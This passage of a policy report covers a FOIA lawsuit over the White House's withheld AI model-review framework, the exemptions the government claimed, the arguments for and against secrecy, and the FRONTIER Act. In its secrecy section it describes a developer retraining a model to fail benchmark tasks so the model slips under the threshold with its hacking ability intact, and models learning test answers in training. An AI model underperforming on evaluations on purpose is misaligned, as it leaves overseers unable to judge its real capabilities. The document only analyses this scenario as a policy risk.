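The order requires agencies to keep the benchmarking process classified. It does not classify the framework or require its publication, so the White House could choose whether to release it. Axios reported that policymakers and other observers had expected to see the framework's details, but the White House decided in August to keep the text private. An official told Axios on August 3 that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

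Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Properly classified records are exempt, but merely wanting to keep records private is not grounds for withholding them.

### The records lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent records requests to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In its letter to the bureau, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked first for the complete text of the framework. It also asked for the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

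ONCD answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had few staff and resources to search for the records. In an email quoted in a declaration from Protect Democracy (2026), ONCD promised to release them "subject to FOIA Exemptions". Protect Democracy sued on September 1. It asked the court to order ONCD to search for the records by September 15 and to release them, or explain why it was withholding them, by September 30.

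In a joint status report on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, and records on legal authority. The Information reported that the administration later refused to produce key documents "despite an agreement" reached that month. The government did not necessarily break the agreement by refusing, because an agreement to search and respond would still have let it claim exemptions.

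ONCD refused the request on October 30, in a letter on behalf of all four agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) in full and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The records are the framework, a draft executive order and the 28 records on trusted partners.

| Exemption | What it protects | Records it was used for |
|---|---|---|
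| 1 | Properly classified national security information | The framework and the partner records |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | The framework and the partner records |
| 4 | Companies' confidential commercial information | The partner records |
| 5 | Privileged communications, including advice to the president, internal deliberations and legal advice | The framework and the draft order |

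Exemption 1 is probably the government's best defence of the framework's secrecy, because judges usually defer to officials on national security. In the letter, ONCD claimed that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

Exemption 3 looks weaker. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A report of an unpatched flaw would clearly qualify, but it is less clear that rules written by officials would. Protect Democracy wanted the records partly so that Congress could see how officials were using the law before deciding whether to renew it. GOLD EAGLE also depends on that law.

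Exemption 5 lets officials discuss a decision frankly before they make it. It generally gives less protection to a finished policy, and the White House said in August that the framework was complete. The government might reply that the July 31 document was still a draft, or that the privilege for presidential communications covers final documents too. A federal court in Washington limited that second argument in 2013, when it ordered the release of a directive by President Obama on global development, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers.

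Exemption 5 more plausibly covers the draft order, which is dated before Trump signed the final version and reportedly includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The draft is also the only record on legal authority that the government listed. The agencies may not have written a separate legal analysis of the finished framework, or their search may have missed one. They listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's participation terms.

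Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Any judge who decides the dispute can read the documents in private and order the government to release all or part of them.

### Whether the framework was classified in August

The claim to Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what officials did in August. In its September motion, Protect Democracy argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, citing the official's remark to Axios and the fact that the White House had shown the framework to companies. The remark was general and did not name the framework. The briefing is better evidence, because people who knew what was said there described the contents to several newsrooms the same day, which would have been a serious breach if the contents were classified.

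Officials may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, but only case by case and with a senior official involved. Companies may also have seen an unclassified version or a summary.

The most likely explanation may be that only part of the text is classified. The framework has to refer to the benchmark, and a sentence that reveals something about the threshold would be secret under the order. But that would justify removing only that sentence, and the government would need its other exemptions to withhold the rest of the seven pages.

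The partner records raise the same question, because most are emails to AI companies, and officials cannot lawfully send classified information by ordinary email. The government would normally have to explain in a sworn statement who classified the records and why. If that statement also included dates, it could settle much of the question.

### The case for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. The White House has not published a fuller defence of this secrecy, though a strong one can be made.

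A published threshold would be easy to game. Suppose the threshold is 60 out of 100 and a model scores 63. A developer that knew the threshold and the tasks could retrain the model to fail a few of them, then release it with a score of 58 and most of its hacking ability intact. Publishing the tasks would also let models learn the answers in training, as may have happened with ExploitBench.

Publishing test results could help attackers. If officials reported that a model could reliably break into a certain type of industrial controller, criminals would learn which model to misuse and which targets to try, perhaps before operators could install a patch. The choice of test tasks could also show foreign governments which weaknesses the NSA knows about.

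A public list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations have a powerful unreleased model. Some of those organisations will have weaker security than the model's developer. The list would also reveal some of the developer's customers to its competitors.

Secrecy matters more in a voluntary scheme because a developer that expected the government to publish its model's weaknesses or its customers' names could decline to take part. Officials would then learn less about the models that worry them most.

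These are strong arguments for keeping the tasks, the exact threshold and fresh results secret. But secrecy does less to stop gaming by the largest companies. A developer that submits several models and learns which ones are covered can compare those decisions with its own test scores and gradually estimate the threshold, which a small company with one model cannot do.

### The case against secrecy

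Outsiders cannot see how the test is run, so they cannot judge, for example, whether the NSA allows enough attempts and a large enough token budget. Protect Democracy cited an essay in which Jake Taylor, whom it described as CAISI's founding director, argues that trusted, independent testing standards are worth the risk of disclosure. The public testing tools he proposes would help researchers check methods, but the tasks used for the threshold would still have to stay secret.

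Favouritism is also hard to detect without the selection criteria. Justin Hendrix, who runs Tech Policy Press, told the court that his journalists wanted to investigate whether access had favoured government insiders but could not get the basic facts. There is no public evidence of such favouritism, but that is not very reassuring when the relevant records are secret.

The planning problem also affects founders and investors. Tom Chavez, an investor who starts AI companies, said founders were making early decisions "blind". Griff Bohm of the investment firm Juniper Ventures argued that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule if they know what it is, but not on an unknowable one. His firm invests in companies that test and verify AI systems, and he said they need a specification to build for. Bohm supports review before release and objects only to the secrecy.

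Arthur Rothrock's litigation-software company, Legion LegalTech, lost access to two Anthropic models on June 12 without notice. He told the court that he could not find out whether the government might suspend another model his product relies on, or whether competitors had early access. But the June suspension came under export-control law, before the framework existed, so publishing the framework would not necessarily warn him of another suspension.

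These statements come from supporters of the lawsuit, some of whom have money at stake. Their complaint about uncertainty is still plausible, because even companies in contact with the White House were unsure. Axios reported on September 9 that sources still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. On the definition, one source said, in effect, that developers would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

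Secrecy could weaken the scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process.

Josh Becker, a California state senator, told the court that legislators could not align a pending bill on AI standards with federal rules they were not allowed to read. Conservative and libertarian groups also object. The Cato Institute (2026) called the testing regime a black box and linked the secrecy to its wider concerns about the rule of law and licensing.

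### What officials could publish

Most of the feared harms come from particular details, so officials could withhold those and publish much of the rest.

| Part | Main risk of publishing it | What officials could release |
|---|---|---|
| How to apply, who decides, deadlines and ways to object | Very little | The full text |
| Legal authority | Less frank legal advice | The laws relied on, without the advice |
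| Test methods | Some help with gaming | The general skills tested, number of attempts and token budgets |
| Tasks and exact threshold | Gaming, and clues to what the NSA knows | Nothing while they are in use |
| A model's results | Help for attackers | A summary after general release and the most urgent patches |
| Trusted partners | Attacks on partners, and exposure of customer lists | The selection criteria and approximate numbers by industry |

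This kind of publication has precedents. UK AISI publishes success rates, token budgets and the general design of its cyber ranges without giving readers a working attack. Anthropic named its main launch partners when it announced Mythos Preview in April, though it could ask their permission first.

In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to banking rules and argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules more than the results, because American bank supervisors publish their standards but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

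The officials who write summaries choose what to leave out. An independent expert with a security clearance could compare each summary with the full results. Without such a check, readers would have to trust the agency that ran the test. Regular summaries also looked unlikely in late 2026, because CAISI had been told in June to pause its public reports.

### Requests and proposals in Congress

Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, sent the administration a letter on August 3 with nine questions about how the government decides to restrict a model (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked whether outside experts could help with benchmarking, how a company could rebut a finding, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked how agencies record the model changes they request informally.

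The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format is sensible because it would let the public see the procedure while Congress received the sensitive details. If the administration replied, its answer did not make the framework public, since ONCD was still withholding the text at the end of October.

On September 9, more than two dozen organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but call for the release of the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that pressure to publish had grown since OpenAI's breach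 of Hugging Face and the release of Astra. The coalition's central request was refused in October.

The most detailed alternative is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give oversight to a new civilian official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and redacted reports of annual independent audits. All developers of frontier models would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

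The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. This group includes companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

The bill would then let the secretary suspend a model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

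Under these rules, Commerce would have needed to find that Fable 5 posed a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The narrow jailbreak that Anthropic described would probably not have met that standard, but officials might have argued that the model's overall hacking ability did. A provisional order could have kept Fable 5 offline for more than twice the actual 19 days, but Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, which is the main benefit of the rules.

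The bill is an incomplete check on the White House framework. It uses the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order, so it also misses smaller models that are good at hacking. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill's emergency procedure is the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but they might still use export controls by giving a different reason. The summary also contains no requirement to publish the White House framework or the NSA's benchmark.

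The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defended uniform standards as better than a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Representative Obernolte's office. A state legislator such as Becker would get more public information about developers but lose much of the power to act on it.

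LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the sponsors introduced the bill on July 23 and the House referred it to two committees the same day. As of early September, the record showed no further action. That left the FOIA case as the most immediate outside check. The judge in that case can order officials to release the framework, but cannot rule on whether the NSA set a sensible threshold or chose trusted partners fairly.
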